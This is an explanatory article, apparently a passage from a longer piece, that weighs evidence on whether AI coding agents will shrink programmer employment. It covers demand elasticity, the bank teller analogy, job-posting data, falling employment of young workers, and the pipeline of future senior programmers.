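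Karpathy got the scores by sending one of Google's Gemini models a scoring guide and a description of each occupation. Software developers scored 9 and roofers 1. *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis* (Ma, 2026) reports that occupations paying over $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, while those paying under $35,000 averaged 3.4. Many people took this as a prediction of doom for office workers. Karpathy removed the chart on Sunday, complaining that people had "wildly misinterpreted" it.

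The version on his website has a warning that a high score doesn't mean a job will disappear. The scores leave out growth in demand, legal barriers and people's preference for dealing with a human. Karpathy notes there that demand for software "could easily grow as each developer becomes more productive".

His scoring guide makes the misreading more likely, though, because he tells the model to consider whether AI will make workers so productive "that fewer are needed". That is a question about job losses, yet the score ignores the extra demand that could prevent them. He also gives software developers as an example of a job that should score 8 or 9, so their 9 is not an independent finding. The overall ranking is reasonable, since the think tank CSEP found that it broadly agrees with economists' measures of exposure.

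### How much more software would people have to buy?

The demand for programmers depends on two quantities:

hours of programming = amount of software × hours per unit of software

If agents halve the hours needed to build software, programmer employment rises only if people buy more than twice as much of it. Suppose an agency builds 50 websites a year at 40 hours each. If agents cut that to 20 hours, the agency needs orders for 100 sites a year to keep the same staff busy. With 80 orders it needs 20% fewer programmers, and with 150 it needs 50% more.

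The number of orders depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 1.5%. The table shows how programmers' employment changes when the hours per unit halve. In the middle column, the price halves too. In the last column, programmers' pay makes up 60% of the original price and the other costs stay the same, so the price falls by 30%.

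| Elasticity | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | −29% | −40% |
| 1 | No change | −29% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −15% |
| 2 | +100% | +2% |

So Karpathy's argument holds only if customers buy much more software as it gets cheaper, especially if much of the cost of software lies outside programming. He didn't estimate how much more they would buy. Crane and Soto, two Federal Reserve economists, set out both possibilities in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) and conclude that theory can't settle which is right. They think a large rise in demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

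More demand for software may not mean more demand for programmers, either. An agent made the dashboards and single-use apps that Karpathy wanted more of in June, so they add to the supply of software without giving any programmer a job. Crane and Soto also point out that people in other occupations may start to do some of the coding themselves.

### What happened to the bank tellers

Karpathy's story about the tellers is right about the first few decades of cash machines. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bank has 10 branches with 20 tellers each, and the machines reduce that to 12 per branch. The bank needs 120 tellers instead of 200 if it opens no new branches, but 204 if it opens seven more because branches are now cheaper to run.

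But the story leaves out the later effect of online and mobile banking. Customers had less reason to visit a branch, so banks closed branches and the number of tellers fell. The Burning Glass Institute's *Introducing*, a newsletter about research on jobs, describes banks replacing tellers with hybrid roles that require digital skills and complex problem-solving. It warns that this is a particular problem for workers without degrees.

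The cash machine took over part of a bank teller's work, while the phone removed much of the need for the branch. Coding agents could have either effect. They are like the cash machine when an agent writes the online shop's gift-wrapping option and a programmer specifies and reviews it. Karpathy's own favourite examples are more like the phone, because they remove the need for an app and for programmers to maintain it. He decided that MenuGen and many smart-home apps "shouldn't exist".

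### More job advertisements

US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. This supports Karpathy's optimism, but the rise started from a very low point. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* shows that software postings more than doubled in the hiring boom of 2022, then fell further than those in any other field. By mid-2026 they were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level.

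Indeed Hiring Lab starts its comparison with the launch of Claude Code and calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". It was probably mostly a coincidence at first. Few programmers used agents every day in the spring of 2025, and METR found in a trial that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Agents may have done more to sustain the rise later. Fortune (2026) reports that over 47% of software job advertisements mentioned AI in April 2026.

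The mix of seniority levels in software job advertisements hardly changed in the year to May 2026. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in advertisements, but they were already 69.3% of all software advertisements in early 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Only 4.5% were for entry-level roles, compared with 46% across all occupations at the latest count. Between 2019 and 2025, mid-level roles lost the most ground in tech, with their share of advertisements falling by 7.7 percentage points, while the entry-level share fell by just over one.

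Payroll records and household surveys are better evidence of who is working than job advertisements are, because AI makes it easier to write advertisements for jobs that nobody seriously intends to fill.

### Fewer young workers

Crane and Soto used a monthly US household survey to count people in jobs that involve a lot of programming, about 3.7% of all workers. This group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 1% a year afterwards.

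Some of this slowdown might have happened because the industries that employ programmers were struggling. To check, Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. This correction excludes programming jobs lost when a software company, for example, cuts every kind of job by 10%, but still counts those lost when it cuts only programmers. After the correction, annual growth in programmers' employment was still about three percentage points lower than before ChatGPT. Over three years, that means roughly 9% fewer programmers than there would otherwise have been. The paper appeared in March 2026, too early to test the effect of the December models.

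*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for several million US workers up to June 2026 to compare the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with the rest. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

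These exposed occupations include many besides programming, such as customer service, and the gap remains when the economists exclude computer jobs. For programmers, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that young developers' employment fell by 20% while software job listings rose by 15%. Both can be true if employers fill most of the new vacancies with older developers.

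The gap was already 15% in July 2025, five months before the change Karpathy describes, and it grew by four more percentage points over the next eleven months, with no clear break in December. Companies may not have adjusted their hiring to the newer agents yet, so these figures are a poor test of how those agents will affect jobs.

### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

Employers had other reasons to hire fewer people after 2022. Interest rates rose, which made borrowing for new projects more expensive. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then had more staff than they needed. Researchers at the New York Fed have blamed remote work for much of the trouble that recent graduates are having, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. A manager who rarely meets a beginner may find it harder to train one.

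Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen behind by 18 percentage points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left this gap unchanged, adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9. With all three adjustments, the gap was 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

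The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case AI explains less of the gap. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, graduates are the people it would hurt, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists were looking for. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They also acknowledge that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and that some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT.

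Over-hiring explains the fall in software vacancies from their 2022 peak better than it explains a gap that was still widening in 2026. It also doesn't easily explain why older workers in the same occupations weren't affected. However, a hiring freeze for any reason hurts young people most, because older ones already have jobs.

The youngest workers fell behind mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs, so the layoffs that companies blame on AI seem less important than the headlines suggest. Ma reported in March that more companies were citing AI when they announced layoffs, and that sceptics considered it a scapegoat for earlier over-hiring. Executives who hired too many people in 2021 have a reason to blame AI, but some of their claims may still be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found tentative signs of more layoffs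 among graduates in AI-exposed jobs in California.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US shows a similar pattern across office work, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

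That total includes white-collar workers other than programmers, and it doesn't prove that AI is the cause. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The fall began in 2023, when coding agents barely existed. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

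### Where will the next experts come from?

If agents do multiply expertise, as Karpathy believes, people still have to acquire that expertise. Entry-level jobs have traditionally trained people as well as getting work done, as Stanford Social Innovation Review points out, but an agent can do the work without training anyone.

The shipping bug in the online shop is the kind of job a company might once have given a beginner. A beginner who fixed it by hand would have seen the invoice test fail and discovered that the program contained two copies of the same rule. A few years later, when reviewing someone else's fix, that person might have asked whether the refund code contained a third copy. If an agent fixes the bug in five minutes, the beginner may never learn to look for other copies. Anthropic's experiment with the chatbot suggests that this is a real risk, though people who asked for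 explanations did well.

A shortage of senior programmers would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 100 senior programmers, four of them retire each year, and a beginner takes five years to become senior. If the industry starts hiring two beginners a year instead of four, it will still have 100 seniors after five years. After fifteen it will have 80. By then agents may have reduced the need for senior programmers too, or they may have made each one so productive that companies want more of them.

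New graduates now make up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15% before the pandemic, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire that CareerForce quotes. But in a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers, 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and only 13% said they had reduced it (Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026)). The survey covered many industries, and it counted employers rather than jobs, so a company that stopped hiring 1,000 graduates would carry the same weight as one that hired two more.

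Most companies would benefit from a good supply of senior programmers, but none has to train its own. A company that trains a beginner pays for several years of slow work and mistakes, and a competitor can then hire that person away with a higher salary. Companies had this problem long before AI, but they put up with it partly because beginners did useful routine work while they learned. Routine work is now what agents do most cheaply.
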